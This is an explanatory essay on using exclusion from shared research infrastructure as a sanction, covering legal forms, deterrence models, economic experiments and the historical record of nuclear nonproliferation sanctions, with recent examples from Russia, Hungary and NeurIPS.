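# Exclusion from Shared Research Infrastructure as a Sanction, and Whether It Drives Actors Underground

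## What does it mean to punish someone by cutting off shared research resources?

Excluding a party from shared research infrastructure means withdrawing its access to something many parties use, such as a particle accelerator or a grant programme. The state, laboratory, conference or company in control usually does this because of something the party or its government has done. The excluded party loses the benefits of cooperation. Supporters expect the threat of that loss to deter others from similar conduct, while critics expect excluded parties to build their own equipment, find other partners and continue their work where fewer people can observe it. The same dispute now arises over artificial intelligence, where a small number of firms and governments control the strongest models and the chips that run them.

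Hathaway and Shapiro (2011), in *Outcasting*, study this kind of penalty in law. They use "outcasting" to mean denying the disobedient the benefits of social cooperation and membership, and they trace it from medieval Iceland and the law of the Catholic Church to the World Trade Organization and the Universal Postal Union. They argue that it is real law enforcement even without a police force behind it. One limit they list, which matters a great deal for research, is that outcasting requires cooperative benefits to take away. How much exclusion hurts therefore depends on the outside option, which is whatever the excluded party can still obtain without the shared resource.

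### What counts as shared research infrastructure

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2021/695 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2021), which set up the research funding programme Horizon Europe, defines research infrastructures as facilities that provide resources and services for research communities. The definition covers major equipment, archives, computers, data networks and anything else "of a unique nature and open to external users". Outsiders who use such a facility can lose access to it, and the loss is serious because a unique facility is hard to replace.

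That definition is too narrow for a study of sanctions because it leaves out grants and conferences. A wider one covers facilities, programmes, publication venues, networks, computing power or models that many parties use under common rules. CERN, the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva, is a facility. Horizon Europe itself is a funding programme. NeurIPS, a yearly AI conference where researchers present peer-reviewed papers, is a publication venue. SWIFT, the messaging system banks use to send one another payment orders, is a network. It carries no scientific data, but its members can lose access in much the same way. A national supercomputing centre that allots processor hours to outside groups provides computing power, which is used to train and run AI systems, among other things.

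### The legal forms, and who decides

After Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, organisations excluded it in an unusually wide range of ways. *Outcasting the Aggressor* (Buscemi, 2022) tabulates the measures that thirteen international organisations took against Russia in the next four months.

Suspension was the most common form of exclusion. A suspended member temporarily loses some or all of its rights but remains a member. The other members normally decide, and their rules set the majority required. The International Council for the Exploration of the Sea suspended Russia by 18 votes to 1, with one abstention. The OECD needed unanimity to suspend Russia from its Nuclear Energy Agency.

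Expulsion ends membership, and only one of the thirteen organisations went that far. The statute of the Council of Europe, the continent's main human rights body, allows a committee of ministers to suspend a member that seriously violates the Council's principles, invite it to withdraw, and expel it if it refuses.

Declining to renew an agreement is a quieter way to exclude a partner. When its governing council decided to end cooperation with Russia and Belarus, CERN (2023) explained that such agreements run for five years and renew automatically unless one side gives written notice at least six months before expiry. A party that uses such a clause need not prove a breach by the other side.

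Refusing service to an actor stops the benefits it receives without changing its formal status. The International Labour Organization halted technical cooperation with Russia, except for humanitarian work, and stopped inviting it to meetings where invitations were discretionary. The secretariat of INTERPOL, which links the world's police forces, restricted Russia's use of INTERPOL's services on its own authority. Private bodies mostly work this way too. A conference's organisers or a company's management can turn someone away without a vote of the users.

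Buscemi worries mainly about legality. Five of the thirteen organisations, including CERN, acted without a specific provision in their rules. Under the marine science council's founding treaty, members can lose their rights only for unpaid dues. Russia also had no formal way to appeal. The missing provisions matter for deterrence too, because an unwritten penalty can hardly have frightened anyone beforehand. Russian officials may have guessed that a large war would cost them some scientific ties, but nobody had told them which ones, or what they would have to do to get them back.

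### Four purposes

People who impose an exclusion may want any of four things from it, and they often announce several at once.

Deterrence means threatening a penalty to prevent a violation. Compellence means using a penalty already imposed to make a violator stop or reverse course. The standard definition of economic sanctions, which *International Economic Sanctions* takes from Hufbauer and colleagues (2007), covers both withdrawing normal relations and threatening to do so, and the threat is the part that deters. Denial aims to make the target less able to do something, whatever the target wants. Condemnation is a statement to the offender and everyone else that the conduct was wrong.

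In *How and When Do Sanctions Work?*, Biersteker and van Bergeijk insist on scoring such purposes separately. They report results from the Targeted Sanctions Consortium, a research group that examined United Nations sanctions aimed at particular people, groups or goods. Measures meant to coerce a change of behaviour worked 10% of the time, while those meant to constrain a target or send a signal worked 27% of the time. These were mostly cases of armed conflict and terrorism, so the percentages do not carry over to laboratories. The gap still shows that judging every measure by whether the target gave in would overlook many that succeeded at constraining or signalling. The comparison has no separate category for deterrence. Biersteker and van Bergeijk hold that threatening sanctions works better than imposing them, but successful threats are not counted because no sanction follows.

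In December 2022 the Council of the European Union, acting on a proposal from the European Commission, cut off a group of Hungarian institutions from new EU grants. There were 30 of them, including 21 universities, according to Science|Business' *Orbán election defeat brings hope Hungary's Horizon Europe ban will be lifted*. Viktor Orbán's government had placed them under foundations whose board members had close links to the government and held their seats for life. The declared aim was to protect the EU budget. The measure worked at once as denial, since money that the EU did not commit could not be misspent, but it failed as compellence for more than three years. Hungary notified the Commission of a further law in December 2024, but the Commission found that it did not do enough about the risk of conflicts of interest on the boards, as PubAffairs Bruxelles' *Commission considers that Hungary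 has not sufficiently addressed breaches* reports. Orbán then lost the election of April 2026. The Council lifted the measures in October, after the new government had adopted anti-corruption reforms, according to Euronews' *EU ends anti-corruption funding curbs on Hungary, freeing €4.2bn* (2026). Whether the exclusion contributed to this outcome depends on why Hungarians voted as they did.

Condemnation can also interfere with the other aims. Buscemi notes that a suspended state may prefer to withdraw, which saves face at home and lets it give its own account of events. Russia withdrew, or tried to, from three organisations in 2022, and once a member has left, the others have less leverage over it. A divided vote on suspension may also weaken the message. In the United Nations and the Organization of American States, governments were fairly united in condemning the invasion but more divided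 over suspending Russia. The UN General Assembly suspended Russia from the Human Rights Council by 93 votes to 24, with 58 abstentions.

### Conduct, affiliation and capability

A threat can change behaviour only if the person threatened has some way to avoid the penalty. Exclusion for conduct meets that condition. In its 2022 decision on Hungary, the Council of the European Union objected that senior politicians could still sit on the boards of the foundations, and that from 1 November 2022 Hungary had reopened a legal exception that let them do so. A government reading that text would know what to repeal. The decision therefore gave an assurance, meaning a credible promise that a party that complies will keep or regain access.

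When exclusion is based on nationality or affiliation, by contrast, good behaviour makes no difference to access. The two grounds are distinct. CERN ended relations with Russian institutions but kept them with Russian scientists affiliated elsewhere, and Physics Today's *With no end in sight for the war in Ukraine* reports that a separate agreement with an international institute in Dubna, near Moscow, stayed active. A physicist at an excluded institution could keep access by changing employer, which gives a reason to move but no particular reason to oppose the war.

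Whether an exclusion punishes conduct or affiliation depends on whose position one takes. The 2022 measure was about conduct for the Hungarian government, but about affiliation for a chemist at one of the 21 universities, who had not appointed the board and could not dismiss it. Most exclusions of this sort burden researchers in the hope that the effects will reach a ministry, but showing that they do requires separate evidence.

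Affiliation rules also tend to spread to people they weren't meant to cover. In March 2026 NeurIPS published a policy that, as Baptista reported for Reuters, would have banned papers from researchers at any entity under US sanctions. China's largest federation of technology professionals called a boycott, and the conference reversed the policy within days. NeurIPS (2026) blamed a miscommunication with its lawyers and said its handbook had linked to a government search tool that covered far more restrictions than the conference had to obey. This was nearly a case of over-compliance, in which third parties shun even those members of a targeted group whom no sanction covers.

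Unlike punishments, export controls are based on what a buyer could do with a technology, so a laboratory with a spotless record may still need a licence for an advanced chip because of the country it is in. The US Commerce Department's Entity List, a register of foreign organisations that need a licence to receive US technology, has features of both. A listing can look like a punishment because officials add names one at a time and often cite something the organisation did, but its practical effect is to deny a capability. A control meant to deny a capability succeeds if the target cannot find a replacement, even if the target resents the control and changes nothing, whereas a penalty meant to deter has failed if the violation happens anyway, however much the violator then suffers.

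### What "going underground" covers

The fear that exclusion drives people underground conflates four responses. Substitution is building or buying a replacement for the lost resource. Realignment is moving to other partners who still offer access. Concealment is continuing the work while making less of it visible to outsiders. Evasion is continuing to use the forbidden resource covertly or through intermediaries, for instance by running jobs on a foreign colleague's supercomputer account.

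Only concealment and evasion involve hiding, and either can happen without the other or without substitution. A party may become wholly independent and still publish everything. Hungary substituted openly when it answered its exclusion with a national programme called HU-Horizon. Telex's *Another door closed for Hungarian researchers* (2025) shows the head of the state research office presenting the programme at the University of Debrecen in 2024. A laboratory might also conceal its work by no longer publishing, while still using the equipment it always had. Evasion suggests a lack of independence, because a party that still risks smuggling itself in has presumably found nothing as good elsewhere.

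How much each response matters depends on the purpose of the exclusion. Substitution defeats denial, and it weakens compellence because a party with its own machine has less reason to bargain for access to the shared one. Realignment does similar damage and also gives another partner a stake in the arrangement. Concealment may leave denial intact, but it is the worst outcome for anyone who mainly wanted to know what the other side was doing. An exclusion meant only to condemn still serves its purpose under all four responses.

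These responses can begin before the penalty. Biersteker and van Bergeijk point out that targets who expect sanctions prepare by stockpiling, setting up substitutes at home and shifting to other markets. They also note that a sender with a record of strong sanctions gives possible future targets a reason to avoid close ties with it. A threat can therefore both deter a violation and encourage independence, perhaps in the same country.

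### Telling deterrence from displacement

If exclusion deters violations, they should become rarer among parties that could lose access, compared with similar parties that could not. If it displaces them, they should continue at about the same rate, but with other equipment, other partners or less publicity. Published papers, joint authorship and research budgets can show fairly well whether a party has switched equipment or partners. They are poor evidence of whether it has stopped or continued in secret, because the public record shrinks in both cases. To tell the difference, an investigator needs evidence the party does not control, such as customs records, satellite images, inspections or testimony from people who have left.

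It is harder to find a comparison group for the excluded. Senders do not choose their targets at random, and threats that work drop out of the record because no sanction follows (the selection effect). Exclusion is also rarely the only pressure on a target. Russian institutes lost their Western partners while their country was at war and under broad economic sanctions, so a fall in their output has several possible causes. The exclusion of Hungarian universities was part of a larger dispute. Xinhua's *Hungary regains access to 4.2 bln euros in EU funds* (2026) reports that the EU had also frozen about €6.3 billion in regional development money, which probably mattered more to the government than the research grants.

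Hungary offers something close to a control group, because the ban covered universities under the foundations and left other Hungarian universities eligible. Comparing the two groups could give a decent estimate of the grants and partnerships lost through exclusion, after allowing for existing differences between them. The comparison could not show whether exclusion changed anyone's conduct, because the conduct in question was the government's, and both groups had the same government.

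## When should the threat of exclusion deter, and when should it backfire?

The threat of exclusion should deter a member when its expected loss from exclusion is greater than what it could gain by breaking the rules. The expected loss depends on how good the member's alternatives to the shared infrastructure are and how likely the others are to catch it. The same threat can therefore restrain one member and have no effect on another, and it can weaken as members find substitutes.

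### A simple model

Suppose a member of a shared facility can gain an amount g by violating the rules. The other members detect the violation with probability p, and if they do, they exclude the violator. Access is worth V to the member, and its outside option is worth S. Exclusion therefore costs it V − S, and a member that cares only about these amounts complies when

p(V − S) > g.

In one example, membership is worth V = 100, the chance of detection is p = 0.5 and the gain from violating is g = 15. A member whose outside option is worth S = 60 would lose 40 if the others excluded it. Its expected loss is 20, which is more than the 15 it would gain, so it complies. If its outside option is worth 80, the expected loss is only 10, so it violates. The threshold is S = 70, where the expected loss equals the gain.

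The numbers are invented, but the pattern is general. The threat of exclusion from even an excellent facility may do little to deter members, because its strength depends on how much better the facility is than their best alternative. Better detection can make up for a small advantage, up to a point. The member with an outside option of 80 would comply if the chance of detection rose above three quarters, but a member with an outside option of 90 would violate even if detection were certain.

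Members of the same organisation usually have different outside options. A large country might manage to build its own machine where a small one could not, so a rule that applies equally to both will restrain the small one more. This is a problem if people worry most about the large country's violations.

### Violations that nobody sees

Exclusion can also change the share of violations that outsiders see. Suppose, again for illustration, that ten members would violate the rules if nobody punished them, and outsiders would see half of the violations, leaving five unseen. Suppose also that once the organisation starts excluding violators, they hide their work better or move it elsewhere, so outsiders see only a fifth of the violations that still occur. If the threat deters eight of the ten members, two violate and on average 1.6 violations go unseen, down from five. If it deters only three,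 seven violate and on average 5.6 violations go unseen, which is more than before even though the total has fallen from ten to seven.

If the threat deters d of the ten members, 0.8 × (10 − d) violations go unseen. This is less than five when d is greater than 3.75, so the threat has to deter at least four members to reduce the number of unseen violations.

The more open a system is at the start, the more would-be violators the threat must deter to avoid backfiring. Suppose ten members would each commit one violation, and outsiders would see nine of the violations without any penalty. If everyone the threat fails to deter hides their violation, it must deter nine of the ten just to keep the number of hidden violations from rising. By this measure, exclusion is riskiest in communities that already share a great deal about their work.

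Whether this is the right measure depends on what the violations are. Seven violations are better than ten if only the number of violations matters, but someone who can limit the damage from a violation after learning of it might prefer ten with half of them in the open.

Concealment also weakens deterrence, so a threat strong enough to stop open violations may still leave secret ones worthwhile. The member with an outside option of 60 complied because it faced an expected loss of 20. If it can hide well enough to cut the chance of detection from 0.5 to 0.2, its expected loss drops to 8. It will then violate in secret unless hiding reduces its payoff by more than 7.

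### How threats encourage members to build alternatives

So far the outside option has been fixed, but the prospect of exclusion gives members a reason to improve it. In *A Theory of Economic Coercion and Fragmentation*, Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger (2026) work out what happens when everyone anticipates that response. They study coercion by a dominant country (the "hegemon"), and their main example is a financial service such as an international payment system.

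They argue that a payment system becomes more useful to each bank as more banks around the world join it. A home-grown alternative serves only domestic banks, so it stays small and works less well. The concentration that makes the shared system efficient also leaves its users without a good substitute, which gives power to whoever controls it. Much research infrastructure is concentrated in the same way. Countries pool money for a machine that none would build alone, and researchers submit papers to the conference where other good researchers submit theirs.

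The model has three stages. First, governments tax or subsidise their own firms' use of the hegemon's service and of the home alternative. Next, the hegemon offers each foreign firm continued access if it meets certain demands, which may include payments or political concessions. Finally, firms produce. A firm accepts if what it keeps after meeting the demands is worth at least as much as its outside option. The most the hegemon can extract is therefore the gap between the value of access and the value of the outside option (V − S in the simple model). The hegemon profits from widening that gap, so it also presses foreign firms to use less of the home alternative, which makes that alternative less useful.

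A government that foresees all this expects its firms to end up with no more than their outside option, however good the hegemon's service is. Its best response is to improve that option in advance, because Clayton and colleagues assume that a country cannot build a financial system in the medium run after losing access to the old one. In the basic version of the model, the best policy is to subsidise the home system and ban the foreign one.

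Each country that turns away makes the shared system less useful to those that remain, which gives them more reason to turn away too. Clayton and colleagues call this a "fragmentation doom loop". In the basic model, every country ends up worse off than if each had set its own policies with no hegemon to fear. The hegemon's ability to cut countries off is enough to break up the network, even though it never does so. Countries separate completely in this model because it is so simple. In the general version, they lean away from the hegemon without necessarily leaving altogether.

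The hegemon loses as well, because it has no power over countries that do not use its system. It can do better by committing beforehand to take only a fixed share of what a foreign firm earns with access. If that share is positive but small enough, foreign firms keep part of the gain from using the system, so their governments let them use it and the hegemon collects a modest amount. Clayton and colleagues interpret international bodies such as the World Trade Organization as one way to make such a commitment. For a research organisation, the equivalent would be a charter that allows exclusion only for a short list of serious breaches. The organisation would give up some uses of the threat so that members stay dependent enough for the remaining uses to work.

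A member can blunt a threat long before it becomes fully independent. If the hegemon supplies a share ω of the foreign inputs of some kind that a country buys, withholding them multiplies the price of that bundle by

(1 / (1 − ω))^(1 / (σ − 1)),

where σ measures how easily buyers can switch between foreign suppliers. With the value of 1.78 that Clayton and colleagues use for financial services, the price rises about 19-fold when the hegemon's share is 90%, but only about 8-fold when it is 80%. They conclude that an alternative supplier with a tenth of the market lets a small or medium-sized economy withstand much of the pressure.

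This last result does not apply to every kind of research infrastructure. A payment service can work with a tenth of the market, but a tenth of a particle accelerator is useless. The result fits computing power better because a buyer can get it in small amounts from several suppliers.

The hegemon in the model uses its threat to extract whatever it can, but members who follow the rules have much less to fear from an organisation that excludes only rule-breakers. If those members trust the organisation to keep to its rules, they have little reason to pay for an expensive alternative.

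### Why recorded exclusions look like failures

The selection effect can make an effective threat look useless. Suppose again that the threat deters eight of the ten potential violators. A researcher who studies only actual exclusions will find at most two cases. Both members violated the rules despite the threat, and both may well continue after they are excluded. If they do, exclusion will seem never to work, even though the threat prevented 80% of the violations. These two members are also likely to be those with the best outside options or the most to gain, so their reaction to exclusion is a poor guide to how the other eight would have reacted. The problem is acute for nuclear weapons, because a government that decides early against building them may leave no record of having considered it.

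*The Hidden Hand of Economic Coercion* (Drezner, 2003) looked for disputes that ended with a threat, before any sanctions were imposed. Sanctions hurt both sides, so a target that would rather concede than suffer them should concede as soon as it believes the threat. The remaining targets are those that would rather suffer sanctions or that think the sender is bluffing. Most earlier studies could not test this, because only 5 of the 116 cases in the data set they used had ended with a threat. Drezner instead examined disputes over trade barriers, labour standards and the environment, where American procedures make threats official, so they are easy to count. In 69% of the 195 cases he found, the United States threatened sanctions without imposing them.

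The following table gives the number of cases in which the target made significant concessions. A promise or a new law counted only if the target put it into practice.

| Dispute | Sanctions only threatened | Sanctions imposed |
|---|---|---|
| Trade barriers | 40 of 71 (56%) | 5 of 15 (33%) |
| Labour standards | 15 of 26 (58%) | 0 of 7 (0%) |
| Environment | 35 of 38 (92%) | 20 of 38 (53%) |
| All | 90 of 135 (67%) | 25 of 60 (42%) |

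The difference for trade narrowly misses even a lenient test of statistical significance, but the other two are clear. These differences do not show that a sender would do better to stop at threats, because targets would soon stop believing a government that never imposed sanctions. Some of the environmental targets gave way within days of the sanctions taking effect, apparently because they had expected a bluff. Drezner also points out that senders may keep quiet when they expect a threat to fail, which would make threats look more effective than they are. Most of these threats aimed to end an existing practice. Preventing a violation is somewhat different and probably easier, since the target has nothing to dismantle and can back down without anyone noticing.

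Results from a larger data set are less encouraging. In *Talking to the Hand*, Morgan and Kobayashi (2021) analysed 625 threats of economic sanctions made between 1945 and 2005 on all kinds of issues. Only 134 (21%) brought full or partial concessions before any sanctions took effect. Senders imposed sanctions in 285 of the remaining cases, and 93 of those (33%) succeeded.

The 21% figure appears to reverse Drezner's finding because it covers every threat, including those the sender later carried out, whereas Drezner's 67% covers only disputes that ended without sanctions. When the larger data set is counted Drezner's way, senders succeeded in 39% of the 340 disputes that ended without sanctions and in 33% of those in which sanctions followed. This gap is in the same direction as Drezner's but far smaller. Because the larger data set includes disputes over territory, weapons and human rights,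 it is probably a better guide than trade quarrels to what happens when governments exclude one another over politics.

Morgan and Kobayashi also doubt the usual explanation that threats work because targets weigh the sender's resolve. If that were right, threats should succeed more often when the sender cares a lot about the issue. In their study, threats over military and territorial matters tended to succeed less often, and several related predictions failed too.

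Morgan and Kobayashi suggest that theorists have misunderstood the costs of sanctions. When a government bans trade, the firms affected find new partners, change their business or close. They pay for this adjustment once, and afterwards the sanctions cost them little. Going back to the old partners might mean paying again. Morgan and Kobayashi offer this conjecture to explain their results and did not test it directly, but it fits research well, because a laboratory that has bought its own equipment and retrained its staff does not get its money back when a ban ends.

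### Assurance

The simple model took assurance for granted, since a member that complied was certain to keep its access. Suppose instead that a member which obeys every rule still loses access with probability q, perhaps because of a false accusation, a change of government elsewhere or a rule about nationality. Violating now raises the risk of exclusion from q to p, and the member complies when

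(p − q)(V − S) > g.

With the earlier numbers and an outside option of 60, deterrence fails once q reaches one in eight, which is a low level of mistrust. It fails completely when q equals p, as it does if the organisation excludes everyone from a certain country whatever they do. An arbitrary exclusion can therefore weaken deterrence among other members if they conclude that it could happen to them too. That fear also gives them a reason to invest in alternatives, which raises S and weakens deterrence further.

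Assurance also matters after exclusion. Let r be the chance that an excluded party regains access if it stops the violation. It has a reason to stop if r(V − S) is greater than g. A permanent ban sets r to zero, so although it may frighten members more beforehand, it gives those already excluded no reason to stop. Readmission also becomes less attractive if the excluded party builds its own facilities in the meantime. With an outside option of 60 and an even chance of readmission, stopping is worth 20 to the excluded party, which is more than the 15 it gains from continuing. If its new facilities raise the outside option to 80, stopping is worth only 10, and it no longer has a reason to stop.

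Drezner describes another kind of mistrust, in which a target may refuse a demand it finds tolerable because it expects more disputes with the same sender and fears that conceding now will weaken it in the next one. He argues that sanctions end in long deadlock when the target has this fear and the two sides cannot split the issue. A promise to restore access does not remove the fear, because the target also needs some reason to believe that new demands will not follow. It is more likely to believe this if an independent body applies written criteria than if the excluding government decides when it is satisfied.

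### Experiments in which groups expel members

Economists have tested the threat of expulsion in the laboratory by comparing groups that face it with similar groups that do not. They use the public goods game, in which everyone gains if all contribute to a common fund but each player gains more by holding back.

In *Cooperation under the threat of expulsion in a public goods experiment*, Cinyabuguma, Page and Putterman (2005) put students at Brown University into groups of 16. Each student received 10 experimental dollars in each of 15 periods and chose how much to put into the group's account. Every dollar contributed paid 20 cents to each of the 16 members, so the group received $3.20 but the contributor got back only 20 cents. In the ordinary version of the game, average contributions fell from 67% of the money available in the first period to 8% in the last.

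In the other version, members saw what everyone had contributed and, after each period except the last, could vote to expel people. If at least half of the members voted against someone, that person spent the rest of the game in a second group, whose members received only 5 dollars a period and had no vote. Each person who voted for a successful expulsion paid 25 experimental cents.

Students who played the expulsion version after the ordinary one began by contributing 83% of what they had, before anyone was expelled, and reached almost 98% by the twelfth period. Other students played the expulsion version twice, and in periods 10 to 13 of their second game, everyone still in the original group contributed everything they had. The groups expelled few people, on average between 1.25 and 4.5 out of 16, depending on the treatment. Players who received some votes, but too few for expulsion, tended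 to contribute more in the next period. Average earnings were higher than in the ordinary game, even with the expelled players included.

The expelled members soon stopped contributing because the second group never became large enough to make contributing profitable. In the original group, contributions dropped sharply in the last period, when no expulsion vote would follow. Cinyabuguma and colleagues infer that fear of expulsion had driven most of the cooperation, and that relying on the threat had kept members from learning to trust one another.

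These conditions were close to ideal for deterrence. Detection was certain, the outside option was poor, and assurance was strong because the groups expelled only their lowest or next-lowest contributors.

In the experiment in *Endogenous Group Formation and Public Goods Provision* (Charness and Yang, 2008), expelled players could join another group, form a new one with other unattached players, or return later to their old group. Nine people started in three groups of three. After every three periods, players could leave their group or vote others out, and groups and unattached players could then merge if at least 60% on each side agreed.

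In one version, each token put into the common fund produced more in larger groups, from 1.32 tokens in total for a group of two to 2.58 for a group of nine. Players in this version contributed 90.9% of their tokens on average. In the other version, the benefits of size stopped at four members, and the average was 83.9%. Both averages leave out unattached players and the final three periods of each game, when no votes remained and contributions fell steeply. In comparison groups with fixed membership, contributions ended at around 20% to 30%.

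A better outside option thus did little harm to cooperation, probably because the other groups could see a player's record and would not merge with someone who had contributed little. A low contributor had to improve to find new partners. By Charness and Yang's count, which uses a somewhat subjective cutoff, 39 of the 117 participants went from low contributions to high ones. A permanent ban might have shut many of them out.

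Scale also mattered, much as Clayton and colleagues' model would suggest, because members tended to stay where the group would have been hard to replace. Of the groups with four or more members, 78% survived intact from one round of voting to the next when the benefits kept growing with group size, but only 43% did when the benefits stopped growing at four members.

Outside the laboratory, a new partner may not know what the excluded party did, or may not mind. Every group in these games wanted high contributors, so all had the same reason to reject low ones. A government that shares the violator's aims, or wants its money and expertise, has no such reason to turn it away. The games also involved small numbers of equal players. *The Detrimental Effect of Group Size on Institution Formation* (Detemple and Kosfeld, 2025) found that attempts to set up a sanctioning institution were about 45%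 more likely to fail in larger groups, although individual preferences were similar. Dozens of states may therefore find it harder than a small group of students to agree to have a threat at all.

The experiments also gave players no way to go underground. The software reported every contribution, so no player could hide a violation, and nobody could spend the early periods building a replacement for the group. Expelled players did the group no further harm, because contributing nothing elsewhere took nothing from the remaining members. But a laboratory excluded for dangerous research may still endanger everyone if it continues that research.

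## Has fear of being cut off stopped states from seeking nuclear weapons?

Fear of being cut off has probably kept some states from starting nuclear weapons programmes, mainly states that relied heavily on the United States, but it has seldom stopped a programme already running. Much of the evidence for this comes from Nicholas Miller, a political scientist at Dartmouth College. Most of it concerns the loss of American trade, aid and military protection, which is a bigger threat than the loss of reactors and fuel alone.

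### How civil nuclear help became conditional

A nuclear power programme gives a country much of what it needs for a bomb. It trains physicists and engineers, and its reactors produce plutonium, which a reprocessing plant can separate from the spent fuel. A plant that enriches uranium for reactors can enrich it further for weapons. Paul's *Strengthening the non-proliferation regime* (1996) traces proposals for nuclear sanctions to the Baruch Plan of 1946, an American scheme for international control that recommended punishing violators.

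That plan failed, and from 1953 the United States offered reactors, fuel and training to countries that promised to use them peacefully. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957, gives its members training, equipment and advice, which it calls technical cooperation. It also sends inspectors to check that nuclear material stays in civil use, under a system called safeguards. The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 extended this exchange to all states that joined it without nuclear weapons. They promise not to acquire such weapons and accept safeguards on all their nuclear material, and in return the treaty recognises their right to peaceful nuclear technology.

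American officials understood early that this gave them leverage. Miller's *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* (2017) cites a 1957 National Security Council report predicting that American pre-eminence in civil nuclear technology would make other countries readier to accept safeguards. Suppliers have leverage because there are few of them. When Miller wrote, 31 countries ran nuclear power programmes, but only 12 made fuel rods for light water reactors, the most common type. Eleven of those 12 belonged to the Nuclear Suppliers Group, whose members agree on conditions for their nuclear exports. A country with light water reactors therefore had few other ways to get fuel if the group cut it off, unless it built its own enrichment plant and accepted the suspicion that would follow.

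In 1974 India tested a nuclear device made with help it had received for peaceful purposes, and the US Congress responded with a series of laws. An amendment of 1976 cut off economic and military aid to countries that traded in enrichment technology without accepting full safeguards, and another in 1977 did much the same for reprocessing. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Act of 1978 required countries that wanted American nuclear exports to accept safeguards on all their nuclear facilities, including those the United States had not supplied. The Nuclear Suppliers Group adopted that rule in 1992. The American laws increased the penalty, since a violator could now lose weapons and aid as well as uranium. They also made the penalty more likely, because a president who wanted to overlook a violation had to get around a statute.

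### Miller's study

In *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions*, Miller (2014) tested whether the threat of sanctions worked. He used a global sample of countries from 1950 to 2000, a new data set of US sanctions over nuclear weapons, and detailed case studies of South Korea and Taiwan. He argues that a country's vulnerability depends on how much it relies on the United States for its economy and security. His later book, *Stopping the Bomb* (2018), expands on this work and measures dependence by trade, economic and military aid, and American troops stationed in the country.

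The sanctions that the United States actually imposed against existing programmes succeeded in only 3 of 22 cases (14%). The failures include South Africa from 1975 to 1982, Pakistan in 1977 and 1978, and North Korea from 2002.

The threat of sanctions seems to have deterred some states from seeking nuclear weapons. According to Miller's doctoral thesis (2014), countries that relied on the United States were less likely to seek a bomb after its sanctions policies began in the late 1970s, and this effect explains most of the fall in new programmes. Brown University, Miller's former employer, reports in its profile *Nicholas Miller* that nearly a dozen countries started programmes between 1960 and 1980, and that only Iran and Iraq did so afterwards. Miller's 2017 article also lists Syria among the countries that pursued a bomb. None of these three countries relied on the United States.

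The selection effect reconciles the two results, since the United States ended up imposing sanctions mostly on governments with little to lose. Imposed sanctions could still work if the target had misjudged them. A government might have started its programme before the laws existed, or expected only American sanctions and then faced sanctions from much of the world.

Another possible explanation is that dependent states had less need of a bomb. A country with American troops on its soil may feel safe enough without one, whether or not anyone threatens it with sanctions. The timing supports Miller's explanation, because American protection was decades old by 1976 and the credible threat of sanctions was new. But states rarely start nuclear weapons programmes, so the decline reflects the decisions of perhaps a dozen governments, and other things changed in the same years.

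The result is also limited evidence about shared research infrastructure, because Miller measured dependence on American trade, aid and troops and did not separate out the fear of losing reactors, fuel or training. If a government gave up the idea of a bomb to keep an American garrison, we learn little about what it would have given up to keep a research reactor.

### France, Taiwan and Pakistan

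France tested its first nuclear weapon in 1960, before the threat of being cut off was credible. It had needed American support in the 1950s, but the United States rarely threatened or imposed sanctions on countries seeking the bomb before 1964. President Kennedy at first opposed the French arsenal, but later offered missiles for it if France would join a proposed NATO nuclear force.

Taiwan's survival depended on the United States, whose navy protected it from mainland China. Taiwan began working towards a bomb in the 1960s, before Congress passed any of the sanctions laws. In Miller's account, it had underestimated the danger of sanctions and backed down when the United States made the threat clear in the 1970s.

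*Proliferation Among Friends* (2013), a conference paper on the Taiwanese case, gives a different explanation. It argues that repeated threats to abandon Taiwan militarily and punish its civil nuclear programme did not change the government's determination to acquire nuclear weapons, and that the work stopped because the United States forced Taiwan to accept intrusive inspections. Later events support this reading. Taiwan resumed sensitive work in secret in the 1980s, and it shut down its main research reactor in 1988 only after a senior nuclear scientist defected to the United States with evidence. Dependence still mattered, since a less dependent government could have refused the inspectors, but much of the effect came from what the inspectors could see once they were admitted.

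Pakistan began its programme in 1972, also before the American laws. In 1978, under American pressure, France cancelled the sale of a reprocessing plant to Pakistan. By then Pakistan was also pursuing centrifuges, the fast-spinning machines that enrich uranium, using designs that the engineer A. Q. Khan had taken from the Netherlands. Losing the open purchase left it relying on a secret network of suppliers. The United States cut aid in 1979, but the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan that December. Presidents Carter and Reagan then wanted Pakistan's help against the Soviet army, and they supplied military aid while the nuclear work continued. Pakistan tested its weapons in 1998. It had never relied on the United States as completely as Taiwan did, and after 1979 it had good reason to doubt that the Americans would keep up the pressure.

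### What the critics said

Four scholars reviewed *Stopping the Bomb* in a roundtable, to which Miller replied (Saunders, Coe and colleagues, 2019). They accepted that sanctions had restrained proliferation to some degree, though the historian Jayita Sarkar was the most doubtful. Their objections mostly concern how much of that restraint the American threat caused.

Julia Macdonald pointed out that the Nuclear Suppliers Group also dates from the mid-1970s, so states might have held back because they could no longer buy what they needed. Miller answered that a shortage of suppliers should have restrained all states, but no country firmly aligned with the United States has started a programme since the late 1970s, while several others have. This is a good reply, although supplier controls may still have made the sanctions more effective.

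Sarkar thought American policy looked weak because European governments and firms kept exporting what Washington wanted them to withhold. Miller conceded that before 1980 America's European allies exported enrichment or reprocessing technology to seven countries, among them Pakistan, Iraq and Taiwan, but he found no clear case of a European state sponsoring such a transfer after 1980. Sarkar also listed exceptions to the supposedly universal policy, including the aid to Pakistan and American silence over a suspected South African test in 1979. Miller replied that enforcement had been uneven but much stronger than before 1964. Under his own theory, though, each exception should have weakened the threat for the next government weighing the risk.

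Matthew Fuhrmann wondered whether the Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force from 1970, explained part of the change. When Miller included both treaty membership and dependence in his statistical model, each significantly reduced the odds of pursuing a bomb. Miller added that Libya, Pakistan, South Korea and South Africa all started programmes between 1970 and 1976, after the treaty took effect but before the American sanctions laws existed.

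Andrew Coe argued that the book neglected the Soviet Union. If the United States had let its friends have nuclear weapons, the Soviets would have let theirs have them too, and both superpowers would have lost influence, so they shared an interest in stopping everyone. Miller's reply dealt mainly with the origins of American policy, which he attributes to China's test of 1964. It leaves open how far Soviet cooperation made that policy effective. The Soviet Union also controlled its clients' nuclear programmes through fuel supplies and safeguards, so threats from one superpower may have worked partly because the other would not help the states being threatened.

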